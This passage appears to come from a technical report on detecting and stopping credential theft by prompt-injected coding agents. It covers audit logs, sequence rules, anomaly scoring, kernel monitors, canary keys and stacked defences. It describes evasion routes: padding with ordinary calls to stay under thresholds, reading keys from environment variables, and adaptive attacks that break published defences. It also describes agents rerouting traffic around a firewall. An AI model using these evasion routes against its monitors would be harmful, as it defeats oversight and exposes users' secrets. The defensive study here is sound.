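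A gateway can keep a log that the agent never touches. In an example from Kube Agentic Networking, a gateway refuses an agent's call to delete a customer's data and records the refusal under the agent's trace identifier. An investigator can then compare the gateway's log with the agent's, and a call that appears only in the gateway's log suggests that somebody has tampered with the agent's. But a gateway for MCP traffic doesn't record commands that the agent runs through a built-in shell, such as the one in record 3, so the shop needs records from the host and the operating system for those.

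The shop also has to decide what happens when the logging machine is unreachable. Blocking every call would stop all work, but attackers would have a reason to cause outages if every call were allowed. A reasonable compromise is to block new packages until the connection returns, but let the agent keep reading files while the host saves the records for later.

### Secrets, privacy and volume

A complete log gives thieves a second place to look for credentials. An agent may pass an access token as an argument or open a settings file that contains a password, and an exact log will include both. Messages from MCP's debugging feature must not contain credentials, whereas the NSA wants exact parameters in the audit log. The host can largely satisfy both requirements by replacing each known secret with a label, such as "cloud key 2", before writing the record. An investigator can then tell which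 key to revoke, but a thief can't use the label. Searching for text that looks like a credential will catch some of the remaining secrets, though probably not a password made of ordinary words.

The log also shows how each developer works. According to Last9, Claude Code's prompt events include the user's email address, and tool results may contain customers' personal data. For production systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the full content separately, with its own access controls, and keeping only a reference in the trace. The shop could let all its engineers see times and tool names but let only investigators read the full content.

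The shop could also delete the text sooner than the rest of the log. If it kept the text for 30 days and discovered the theft on day 40, it would still have the hash of the forged message to compare with the tracker's copy.

Storage is unlikely to be a problem for a small team. If the shop's developers give their agents 100 tasks a day, with 40 tool calls per task and an average result of 20 kilobytes, the full results would take up 80 megabytes a day. A one-kilobyte record of each call would add another 4 megabytes. A company with a thousand times as many tasks would collect about 84 gigabytes a day. It could reduce this by storing identical results once, under their hash, since agents often read the same files repeatedly.

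### Payloads that strike again

The log also preserves the attacker's text. If the shop asks a second agent to investigate, that agent may read the forged advice in the stored copy of SHOP-4127 and follow it. The NSA warns of this problem in chains of agents, where one agent can mistake another's output for a prompt.

Leaving out the stored results reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. The arguments in record 3 came from a model that had already read the payload, so they may repeat parts of it. The second agent should start with the fields the host fills in itself, such as times, session identifiers, hashes and decisions. It can use these to find every session in which a shell command soon followed a result from the tracker.

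If the agent also needs the arguments or the stored text, the host should label them untrusted and run the agent without a command line, network access or credentials. A person should then check its findings against the original records, because the payload could still cause the agent to report the package as harmless.

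## Detecting credential access from sequences of tool calls

Agents routinely open settings files and contact the network, so neither call should raise an alarm by itself, but the order of the calls can make them suspicious. If an agent reads a stranger's error report, then opens the file that holds the cloud key, then contacts an address the organisation has never used, someone should investigate. The reverse order would be much less worrying, because a connection that closed before the agent opened the file can't have carried the key.

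Software can check the order of calls in the audit log by comparing each new call with the earlier ones in the session. A fixed sequence rule matches a dangerous order that someone specified in advance. An anomaly model learns from past sessions which calls normally follow which, and flags sequences that depart from that pattern.

A simplified attack makes both easier to explain. Suppose the forged advice in SHOP-4127 tells the agent itself to open the key file and send the contents to a "diagnostic" address, so that every step of the theft appears in the log as a tool call. The package in the original attack hides those steps, so detecting it requires other records.

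### Rules that match a fixed order

A rule for the simplified attack only has to keep two markers for each session:

```
1. The agent reads text from strangers          → set outside_read
2. outside_read is set, and the agent
   opens a credential file                      → set secret_read
3. secret_read is set, and the agent contacts
   an address that isn't on the shop's list     → raise the alarm
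```

CloneGuard, an open-source tool that checks an agent's calls through hooks, applies similar rules in Claude Code and Gemini CLI. According to CloneGuard's *Detection Engine*, one rule matches a read of a sensitive file followed by a web request, and another matches such a read followed by a `curl` or `wget` command to an outside address. Neither rule requires the agent to have read outside data first, so they also cover thefts that outside data did not cause, but they match more legitimate work.

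CloneGuard keeps its marker for a sensitive read until the session ends, so an attacker can't clear it by having the agent make twenty ordinary calls after the read. A time window is easier to evade. Elastic's macOS rule *Sensitive File Access followed by Compression* matches only if a compressed file appears within 30 seconds of the read, so an attacker can avoid it by waiting a minute. But a lasting marker can also cause false alarms. If the agent opens a key file for a good reason, every new address it contacts during the rest of the session raises an alarm, even hours later.

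By default, CloneGuard only reports matches, and the operator has to turn on blocking. It treats three of its six sequence rules as advisory, including one that matches a change to a build file followed by a build, which is common in ordinary programming. Elastic's rule *GenAI Process Performing Encoding/Chunking Prior to Network Activity* matches AI tools that encode data and then open a connection. The rule's notes warn that legitimate data processing can also trigger it.

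A fixed rule misses any sequence that nobody thought of. According to CloneGuard's *Limitations*, the rules also follow only one agent at a time. If one agent read the key and passed it to a second agent, which sent it out, neither session would contain the whole sequence.

### Scoring each step against past sessions

A basic anomaly model sorts calls into a few kinds and counts how often each kind has followed each other kind:

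```
P(next | previous) = times "next" followed "previous"
                     / times any call followed "previous"

score of a step    = −log₂ P(next | previous)
```

Suppose the shop's logs contain 20,000 cases in which the agent read the tracker and then made another call, and in 10 of them that next call opened a credential file. The probability is 10/20,000, or 0.0005, and the score is log₂ 2,000, or about 11 bits. Each additional bit means the step is half as likely.

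The table compares a normal debugging session with the simplified attack, using invented probabilities.

| Step | Normal session | P | Bits | Session with the forged advice | P | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tracker, then source file | 0.70 | 0.5 | Tracker, then credential file | 0.0005 | 11.0 |
| 2 | Source file, then edit | 0.40 | 1.3 | Credential file, then new address | 0.01 | 6.6 |
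| 3 | Edit, then tests | 0.60 | 0.7 | New address, then source file | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 4 | Tests, then source file | 0.45 | 1.2 | Source file, then edit | 0.40 | 1.3 |
| Total | | | 3.7 | | | 20.9 |

The model gives the first step of the attack a high score only because agents at the shop almost never take that step after reading the tracker. It was given no information that credential files are sensitive.

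A step that had never occurred before would have a probability of zero and an infinite score. The usual remedy is to add one to every count. With eight kinds of call, a step that had never followed a tracker read would then get a probability of 1/20,008 and a score of 14.3 bits.

An even simpler baseline only records what has occurred before. Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* works this way on Macs, flagging AI tools that contact unfamiliar domains. It would flag step 2 of the attack, but also the first visit to every new documentation site.

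### Thresholds, new tasks and slow attackers

The total is a poor basis for an alarm because it grows with the length of the session. At the normal session's average of 0.93 bits per step, forty steps of legitimate debugging would total 37 bits, well above the attack's 20.9. The shop could instead raise an alarm for any single step above 8 bits, a probability below 1/256.

False alarms still add up over a long session, as they do with classifiers that scan tool outputs. If 0.1% of harmless steps score above 8 bits, about 3.9% of forty-step sessions will raise at least one false alarm. Raising the threshold to 12 bits would remove many of these, but the detector would then miss the 11-bit step in the attack.

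New tasks are a harder problem. The first time a developer asks the agent to deploy the shop to another cloud region, the agent may read the tracker for open problems, open the credential file and contact an address it has never used. These steps score as high as the thief's because the score measures how rare a step is, not how harmful it is. Keeping separate counts for debugging and deployment would help, but a small team might deploy to a new region only once a year, which isn't enough to learn from.

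An attacker can also evade the model by inserting ordinary calls between the suspicious ones, because each score depends only on the call immediately before. Suppose the agent reads a source file between the tracker and the credential file, then runs the tests before contacting the new address. If agents open a credential file after 0.5% of source files and contact a new address after 0.6% of test runs, those two steps score 7.6 and 7.4 bits. No step reaches the threshold of 8, so the session raises no alarm. The fixed rule would still match, because it keeps its markers through any number of calls in between. The shop should therefore run both, using the model to look for thefts it can't describe in a rule.

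### Learning the order of a whole workflow

*TRACEAEGIS* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learns more than one step at a time. It uses normal sessions to assign each tool to a level. Tools on one level come before those on the next, and tools on the same level can run in any order. For a clinic's agent, it learns that looking up a patient's symptoms comes before choosing a department, but that orthopaedics and psychiatry can come in either order.

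The software then splits each session into short paths through the levels. A language model summarises when each path normally occurs, for instance that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. The software raises an alarm if a new session contains an unfamiliar path, or if a language model finds that the circumstances don't fit a familiar one.

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic's agent and on one that handles purchase requests, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions for each. Half of the abnormal sessions contained a new sequence of calls. The other half kept a familiar sequence but broke its logic, for example by sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. Using the language model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis reached F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, of 0.965 for the clinic and 0.932 for purchasing. The same language model scored 0.850 and 0.842 when it judged the sessions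 without the learned rules. Removing the levels from TraceAegis cut the clinic's score to 0.756.

In the purchasing agent's tests, with each of five language models, TraceAegis caught all 150 anomalous sessions that had a new sequence of tool calls, but missed between 20 and 86 of the 150 that had a familiar one. An attacker who can get what they want through a familiar sequence is therefore much more likely to go undetected.

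In an exercise at a technology company, TraceAegis also caught 132 of 140 planted anomalies in the sessions of an agent that searches code for vulnerabilities. Liu and colleagues give no false-positive rate for this exercise. In the main tests, the two best language models flagged roughly 3% to 8% of normal sessions, a range calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

All three agents follow a set workflow, which makes a wrong order easy to define. But a coding agent reads, edits and tests in whatever order the fault requires, so TraceAegis would probably put most of its tools on the same level, where any order passes. The learned relations also never expire, and new sessions can only add permitted orders, so an attack that got into the training sessions would count as normal from then on.

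### Reading the contents of the calls

If an attack doesn't change the order of tool calls, a detector has to examine their contents. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured how much this helps. Its main data came from RAS-Eval, a benchmark with 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had altered tool-call arguments, results or both.

Zavrak reports the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked session higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A neural network that received only metadata (each tool's name, a hash of its arguments and the length of its result) reached 0.64. When it received embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning, it reached 0.917. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, reached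 0.975.

The attacks in RAS-Eval mostly change what the calls contain rather than their order, so this doesn't make order useless. The shop's simple model also depends on some content, since software has to read a call's arguments to tell a credential file from a source file.

The study also found that dividing sessions at random into training and test sets may have inflated other published results. Both sets then include the same tasks, so a detector can do well by learning which tools each task uses. A metadata detector scored 0.898 with a random division but only 0.640 when no task appeared in both sets. Operators should ask how a vendor divided its data when they read its detection rate.

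Zavrak's better results also have weaknesses. The normal sessions came from eight language models, but all the attacks targeted one, GLM-4-Flash, so the detector may partly have recognised that model's style. On a second benchmark with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best AUROC was 0.784. In one test run, the neural network caught 21 of the 57 attacks that altered only the arguments. The software also cut every text to 512 characters before computing its embedding, so a payload past that point in a long error report would not have affected the score.

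The detector must be trained on labelled attacks, which the shop doesn't have, and it classifies a session only after the last call. By then an attacker may already have the cloud key, so Zavrak recommends the detector for audits and investigations rather than for blocking.

### Why a small error rate can bury a team

Credential theft is rare, so nearly all the sessions a detector checks are harmless, and even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Security researchers call this the base-rate problem. If a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate will raise about 100 false alarms daily.

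CloneGuard's *Evaluation Methodology* reports a much lower rate for the rule that matches a sensitive read followed by a web request. The rule matched 5 of 208,127 coding-agent sessions, or 0.0024%. CloneGuard's developers inspected all five and found harmless test scripts that read a settings file and then made a web request.

The table applies four false-positive rates to 10,000 daily sessions. It assumes that one session a day contains a theft and that each detector catches 90% of thefts. The 90% figure is invented.

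| Detector | False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloneGuard, sensitive read then web request | 0.0024% | 0.24 | 79% |
| A detector with a 1% rate | 1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| Zavrak's XGBoost detector on RAS-Eval | 7.1% | 710 | 0.13% |
| CloneGuard, build file change then build | 15.8% | 1,580 | 0.06% |

With the first rule, a security team would investigate one false alarm about every four days. With the 1% detector, it would investigate more than a hundred alarms for each theft it found, and would probably start closing them without reading them, much as developers approve permission prompts.

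The shop's false-positive rate may be higher than 0.0024%. The tested sessions came from public datasets in which agents fix GitHub issues, and such agents seldom have a reason to touch cloud keys. Agents that deploy software would trigger the rule more often. CloneGuard also acknowledges that none of the sessions used MCP. It gives no detection rate for the rule, and a low false-positive rate doesn't show that the rule catches attacks.

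The shop could find its own false-alarm rate by running the rules over a month of old logs. With 100 sessions a day, even a 1% rate means only one false alarm a day, so a small team can tolerate a more sensitive detector than a large company can.

### Signals from inside the model

Some researchers try to detect the theft before the agent makes any call. An activation probe is a small classifier that receives the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, trained one to detect when a model is about to reveal a credential from its context window.

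The probe uses activations from the last quarter of the model's layers at the end of the prompt, after the model has processed both the credential and the attacker's text. It measures how far these activations are from the average for 500 harmless prompts. On Qwen-2.5 7B, a small open model, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.998 with a false-positive rate of 1.5%. Searching the model's output for the credential reached an AUROC of only 0.73, partly because an attacker can have the model encode the credential before outputting it.

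Chauhan and Revankar warn against taking the near-perfect result as a guarantee. They had placed the credentials themselves, so they knew where in the prompt to find them. The method also needs access to the model's activations, which companies that host models generally don't give their customers. Without the probe, their combined system's detection rate fell from 94% to 71%.

They also built a monitor for attackers who extract a secret a little at a time. It estimates how many bits each reply reveals about the secret, adds up the estimates and blocks the conversation when the total reaches 10 bits. In 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns each, it detected 90% of the leaks, on average at turn 9. Llama Guard, which classified each turn separately, detected 12%.

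The estimate for a single turn can't exceed log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits, so the total takes at least three turns to reach the budget. The conversations that escaped detection leaked their secrets early and then ended. An attacker could also restart the session to reset the total. The 90% result is encouraging but preliminary, because it comes from only 50 conversations, all written by the researchers.

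Neither monitor covers credentials in tool-call arguments, which Chauhan and Revankar call a severe blind spot. The simplified attack on the shop sends the key in such an argument.

### When one approved command does everything

In the original attack, the tool-call log contains one approved `npm install` between a tracker read and a test run. The package itself then finds and sends the credentials. If the shop's anomaly model puts all shell commands into one category, and a shell command follows 15% of tracker reads, the install scores only 2.7 bits. A separate category for installing packages missing from the lockfile would score higher, but developers sometimes add packages, and the alarm would flag the installation, not the theft. CloneGuard's fixed rules don't match either, because the agent never opened a sensitive file through a tool.

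The operating system can record what the log leaves out. Process events show which program started which, file events show what each program opened, and network events show where it connected. For the shop's laptop, they might look like this:

```
09:14:31  coding agent   starts a shell for the approved command
09:14:31  shell          starts npm
09:14:33  npm            connects to the public package registry
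09:14:36  npm            starts node to run the package's install script
09:14:37  node           opens the file with the cloud key
09:14:37  node           opens the file with the GitHub token
09:14:38  node           connects to an address the shop has never used
```

The last three lines match a sequence rule for a read of a sensitive file followed by a connection to a new address. The process events link these lines to the agent, and the time of the command links them to SHOP-4127. Without those links, an investigator would learn only that a program called `node` had opened a file, which happens constantly on a developer's laptop.

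Detection rules often fail to link a file access to the agent that caused it. Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* matches programs by name, such as `claude` or `cursor`, so it would miss a key file opened by `node`. On Linux, it doesn't yet receive events for files that a program only reads. Another rule, *Sensitive Identity File Open by Suspicious Process via Auditd*, can partly fill that gap with Linux audit records. Elastic (2026) also has a rule that gives an alert top priority if the program that caused it, or that program's direct parent, is an AI coding tool. In the shop's case, the agent launched `node` indirectly, through npm and a shell, so this rule wouldn't apply either.

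A better monitor follows the agent's activity across programs and files. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the operating system's kernel. The monitor marks the agent's process, every program it starts, every file those programs write, and any program that later reads one of those files. This matters if the attacker's package leaves a script that another program runs an hour later. In a controlled test, the monitor reconstructed a chain of this kind, linked through a file, that the agent's own trace had missed. It slowed the test workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%. It doesn't follow network connections, though, so the shop would need another source for the last line of the trace.

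*AgentSight* (2025) also uses eBPF, and captures the agent's exchanges with its language model after decryption. An investigator can then trace an opened file back to the text that led the agent to open it. It added less than 3% overhead but, like Cui and colleagues' monitor, it only observes.

A program receives a copy of its parent's environment variables when it starts, so a package can take a key from them without triggering a file event. The only event left to detect is the connection that sends the key out.

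### Whether the alarm comes in time

In the trace, the package takes one second to open the key file and contact the attacker's server. Elastic's rule for sensitive files searches the collected events every five minutes, so even if it matched, the alarm would usually come minutes after the key was sent. Running the search more often would shorten the delay but couldn't reliably catch the theft in time. To prevent the theft, a monitor has to hold the connection while it decides whether to allow it.

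Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, built such a monitor, called Argus. It derives a list of permitted files and addresses from the user's request and adds a general allowlist for services such as package registries. On the shop's laptop, it would work as follows:

1. When `node` opens the file with the cloud key, Argus marks the process as tainted. The taint spreads to its child processes and to the files it writes.
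2. When `node` tries to contact the unknown address, Argus freezes the process before any data leaves.
3. Software checks whether the developer's request named that address. It didn't, so a separate language model judges whether the connection fits the request.
4. If the model says no, or gives no answer in time, Argus kills the process. The agent receives a failed command and can continue with the repair.

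A tainted process can't freely use the general allowlist either, so the package couldn't simply upload the key to the public npm registry.

Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus on 126 attacks and 43 harmless tasks, in which agents ran real shell commands. An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of five runs.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, with Argus | Harmless runs flagged |
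|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

On average, 74.1% of attacks failed with Argus running, including those the agents themselves refused. For credential theft, the figure was at least 73.3% with every model. Argus did much worse against attacks that used ordinary file reads and web requests. On three of the models, only 20% to 47% of these failed. There were also too few harmless tasks to settle the false-positive rate. Argus raised no false alarms in 43 runs, but the true rate could still be about 7%, or 700 a day at the company with 10,000 sessions. However, a false alarm from Argus usually stops one command, not the whole session, and agents completed almost as many tasks with it as without.

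Keys in environment variables remain a weak point. Kashyap and colleagues say taint starts when a process opens a sensitive file, so a package that read a key from its own environment would stay untainted. Argus would still freeze a connection to an unknown address, but it would let the package upload the key to an address on the general allowlist.

The agent also becomes tainted, because it reads the output of its commands. After it legitimately reads a credential file once, the language model must approve every later download from the package registry. Similar over-tainting makes integrity labels awkward for coding agents, although here the agent can keep working while the model decides.

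### Canary credentials

A canary credential is a fake secret that the shop plants so that any use of it raises an alarm. The shop could put several fake cloud keys in the same file as the real one and have its cloud provider report any attempt to use them. The attacker's package would copy all the keys, and the alarm would go off when the attacker tried a fake one. This works regardless of how the package found the file, how it encoded the contents or where it sent them.

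Chauhan and Revankar give a simple formula for the chance of detection. If the attacker can see m real credentials and k canaries and picks one at random, then

```
P(detect) = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)
```

where β is the chance that the alarm fails when the attacker picks a canary. With two real keys, six canaries and a β of 1%, the probability is 6/8 × 0.99, or about 74%. A thief who tries all eight keys will almost certainly set off an alarm, but perhaps not before using a real one. If the order is random, the first key is a canary 75% of the time, so the same fraction roughly gives the chance that the alarm comes before any damage.

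The formula holds only if the thief can't tell the canary keys from the real ones. Chauhan and Revankar generate canaries from the character patterns of real credentials, so that their length and format don't give them away. Context can still reveal which keys are real. For example, if the project's settings name the key that the deployment script uses, the thief can go straight to it, and the chance of detection may drop to almost nothing.

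In their tests, Chauhan and Revankar looked for canaries in the model's replies rather than for attempts to use them. This caught 30% of attacks, with no false alarms. An alarm on use should catch more, since an attacker can disguise a key in a reply but must use the original to log in. But by the time that alarm goes off, the real keys have left the laptop.

Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a canary, so the shop can let software revoke the cloud key and the GitHub token as soon as a canary triggers an alert. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would be unsuitable for this because, even at the shop's hundred sessions a day, it would needlessly revoke the working keys about once a day.

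## What the layers stop when combined

The case for combining defences is that every layer misses some attacks but different layers miss different ones, so few attacks get past them all. Tests leave little doubt that labels, sanitisers, deny rules and detectors each miss some attacks. Whether they miss different attacks is much less certain, and the number of attacks the combined layers stop depends heavily on this.

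### The arithmetic of a stack

Suppose the shop combines a prompt label that lets through 40% of attacks, a text classifier that lets through 30% and a deny rule that lets through 10%. If the three fail independently, getting past one layer makes an attack no more likely to get past the next, and the rates multiply:

```
0.4 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.012, or 1.2%
```

But the label and the classifier both depend on how a model responds to the wording of the payload. Forged advice that reads like an ordinary bug fix could get past both. If 90% of the attacks that get past the label also get past the classifier, the total is three times as high:

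```
0.4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.036, or 3.6%
```

The 90% figure is possible only if the attacks on the shop are harder to spot than those in the classifier's test. If both rates came from the same 100 attacks, 40 would pass the label and 30 would pass the classifier, so at most 30 could pass both, which is 75% of the 40. The stack would then let through at most 3%. Published rates usually come from separate tests with different attacks, so an operator can't rule out the higher figure. If every attack that got past the deny rule also got past the other two layers, the stack would let through 10%, so the label and classifier would add nothing.

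An attacker can also try more than once. If tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Over 100 tries, a pass rate of 1.2% gives the attacker a 70% chance, and 3.6% gives a 97% chance. Anyone with the shop's public key can submit 100 forged reports in minutes, although a report counts as a try only when an agent reads it.

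Tries with the same text aren't fully independent, because a model that ignores a payload once will probably ignore it again. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimated this effect for a very small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. An attacker who made ten tries with different prompts succeeded 99.8% of the time without a warning in the prompt and 99.5% with one. When the attacker only resent one prompt, the success rate fell to 93.6%. That is still high, and an attacker can reword a payload with almost no effort.

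Short tests can understate a defence's weaknesses. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), attacks on a "sandwich" defence, a form of reminder, exposed secrets 0.4% of the time over 25 rounds and 3.8% of the time over 277 rounds. The worst leak was also far more serious in the longer run.

Logs and alarms improve the shop's odds by cutting the number of tries. Suppose each failed attempt has a 5% chance of alerting the shop, which then shuts the attacker out. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds, however long they keep trying, is

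```
p / (p + 0.05 × (1 − p))
```

This gives about 20% for a pass rate of 1.2% and 43% for a pass rate of 3.6%. The 5% is invented, but the calculation shows why the shop should log and review the calls it blocks as well as those it allows.

### Measurements of shared failure

Researchers often measure shared failure with φ, the correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes. It is 0 if two defences fail independently and 1 if they always fail on the same attacks. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven defences against jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules. All 15 pairs with enough data had a positive φ, between 0.30 and 0.75. For the shop's label and classifier, φ would change the share of attacks that get past both as follows:

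```
pass both = 0.4 × 0.3 + φ × √(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7)
          ≈ 0.12 + 0.224 × φ
```

If the deny rule stays independent, φ values from 0.30 to 0.75 would raise the total from 1.2% to between 1.9% and 2.9%. Using models from different companies may help less than hoped, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Decades ago, Knight and Leveson found that separately written versions of a program also didn't fail independently.

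Some of this correlation may come from the attacks rather than the defences. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which also measured a stack of seven, ran one attack twice against a model with no safeguards. The two runs succeeded on much the same requests (φ = 0.62), and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher φ. Some goals are apparently easier to achieve whatever the defence. The same attacks get through whether the correlation comes from the attacks or the defences, but if it comes from the attacks, swapping one classifier for another may not reduce the overlap.

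### NetInjectBench

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of layer on the same attacks. It tests agents that run computer networks and read tickets, alerts and logs, which is where the attacks are placed. Some attacks are blunt instructions to the agent to ignore its policy, while others are more plausible, such as a forged approval from a manager or an urgent notice from a vendor. After reading this text, the agent proposes a single tool call.

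Running 80 attacks on each of three small open models gave 240 attempts per defence. The tests also included 10 legitimate configuration changes that the agent was supposed to carry out. The table gives percentages, and a dash means the test wasn't run.

| Defence | Unsafe actions, blunt attacks | Unsafe actions, plausible attacks | Useful actions under attack | Legitimate changes carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
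| None | 67.5 | 97.5 | 16.7 | 100 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 13.4 | 37.8 | 72.7 | 100 |
| Reminder after the untrusted text | 10.8 | 32.5 | 75.0 | – |
| Spotlighting with fixed delimiters | 8.3 | 28.3 | 77.5 | – |
| Model judge | 5.0 | 15.0 | 84.6 | – |
| Ban on the configuration tool | 5.0 | 5.0 | 94.2 | 0 |
| Policy gate | 0 | 0 | 99.2 | 100 |

The model judge uses a second call to the same model to check the proposed action without seeing the untrusted text. It worked almost perfectly with Llama 3.1 and Mistral but let through 29% of attacks with Qwen2.5. The ban, which the paper calls a static allowlist, did better against attacks but prevented the agent from making the legitimate changes.

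The policy gate is ordinary software that looks up the change in a separate approval system and allows the call only if the tool, device, change and time all match an approved request. A forged approval in a ticket has no effect on it, so the zero follows almost directly from the assumption that attackers can't edit the approval records. The shop has no such records for most commands its agent runs, although the list of packages on its own server serves a similar purpose.

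Shayoni and colleagues didn't test the layers together, but their figures show that the ban and spotlighting often missed the same attacks. Of 240 attacks, the ban let 12 through and spotlighting let 44 through. Ten of the 12 that got past the ban also got past spotlighting, compared with about 2 if the layers had failed independently (12 × 44/240 = 2.2). An operator using both would probably have let through about 4.2% of the attacks, rather than the 0.9% expected from independent failures.

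All 12 attacks tried to obtain the network's internal layout. The ban didn't block them because it covered only the tool that changes configurations, and spotlighting probably missed most of them because a lookup seems harmless. So two layers can miss the same attacks even if they work in different ways.

### Which layers fail together

Prompt labels, reminders, classifiers, model-based sanitisers and model judges are the layers most likely to fail on the same attacks, because they all rely on a model's judgement of text. A payload that sounds like normal work has a good chance of getting past all of them. A judge that never receives the payload is less exposed, though the agent's proposed command may still look reasonable. Human approval partly belongs in this group, because the developer often relies on the agent's own explanation.

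Stripping, integrity labels, sandboxes and egress control don't depend on how an attack is worded, but they can still fail together. If someone at the shop classifies the error tracker as an internal service, the prompt label, the stripping filter and the integrity label could all treat the forged report as trusted. Layers can also fail together if one program implements several of them. If the shop's own MCP server both strips and labels records, a developer who connects to the vendor's server instead loses both protections.

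A layer also gives little protection if the agent is allowed to reconfigure it. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports a second attack from Tenet, in which a company's own agents reroute its email and web traffic around a firewall that is still running. The agents use only access that the company has given them. The shop's agent therefore shouldn't be able to edit the managed settings, the list of approved packages or the proxy.

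### The Attacker Moves Second

An attacker who knows about a defence can design an attack for it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested such attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero in their original tests.

Each automated attack repeatedly proposes a payload, runs it, scores how close it came to succeeding, and uses the score to write better ones. One uses the target model's gradients, which indicate how a change in the text would affect the output. Another trains an attacking model by rewarding it for success. A third keeps the best payloads and has a language model vary them. The researchers also held a contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

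| How the defences work | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Added instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching over 95%, RPO 96–98% |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor over 90%, PiGuard 71% |
| A secret test the attacker isn't supposed to know | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case, MELON 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

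Spotlighting and sandwiching let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks, and MetaSecAlign reported 2%. Two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, defend against jailbreaks rather than prompt injection, and the tests used different benchmarks, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences. They do show that a low rate against a fixed set of attacks is very weak evidence of how well a defence would stop a determined attacker.

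On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The human contestants succeeded on all of them, though their result counts a defence as broken if even one contestant beat it.

Nasr and colleagues tested each defence separately. They report that their attacks also got past combinations of detectors, but they give no rates for these. All 12 defences depend on how a model responds to text, and none is a sandbox, egress allowlist, stripping filter or integrity label. The results are therefore strong evidence against relying on a stack of text-based layers, but they are not evidence about the other four.

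The attackers in these tests also had more feedback than the shop's attacker would get. Against the detectors, for example, the search received the detector's confidence score after every try, while somebody who submits a forged error report learns only whether the package ran. But if anybody can obtain the shop's defences, the attacker could install the same coding agent, set up a copy of the tracker and practise there.

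*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* points out that even a correct measurement of how often layers fail on the same inputs doesn't predict what an adaptive attacker can achieve against the whole stack. The attacker needs only one payload that gets past every layer, and can search for it. Results also vary between attacks. In the same tests, a guard model cut one attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but let through 19% of another attack that had a thirtieth of the budget.

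### Stacks tested as a whole

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested a two-layer defence in unusually realistic conditions. The OpenClaw agent ran on a real server, with working email, chat and web access and a small cryptocurrency wallet. The 169 attacks had goals such as sending out private files, turning off the firewall and running a stranger's code. Without the defence, the share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 10.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

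Instructions posted in a group chat succeeded every time with all five models. The software gave messages from anyone in the group the same role as messages from the agent's owner, so the models could not distinguish them by source. Labelling the messages correctly would fix this without a detector.

The first of the defence's two layers searches text for six kinds of suspicious pattern before the model reads it. The second applies fixed rules to each proposed tool call, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the attack success rate fell from 27.2% to zero. On 123 harmless tasks, the defence blocked 1 of 899 tool calls and held 8 for review.

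The result of zero depends on several favourable conditions. The researchers wrote seven of the rules for resources targeted in the benchmark, such as wallets and firewall settings, and didn't adapt the attacks to the defence. They also count an attack as stopped if the software sent it to a person. This assumes that the person refuses, but few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command.

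The paper doesn't report results for either layer alone. The rules on tool calls must have stopped some of the attacks, because four of them carried their payload in a package's code, where a search of the prompt wouldn't find it. All four had succeeded against the undefended agent.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* tested layers both singly and together, on a model that had been given secrets to protect. A filter on the model's output stopped every leak in 15,000 attacks by itself. A combination of defences that relied on the model didn't stop all leaks, but it made the worst ones less severe. The worst leak in 5,000 attacks scored 0.10 for severity, whereas each of those defences used alone had at least one leak that scored 0.9 or more. The output filter's result is less encouraging for coding agents, because a filter has to recognise what it should block,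 and it is much easier to list three secrets than every command that could steal a key.

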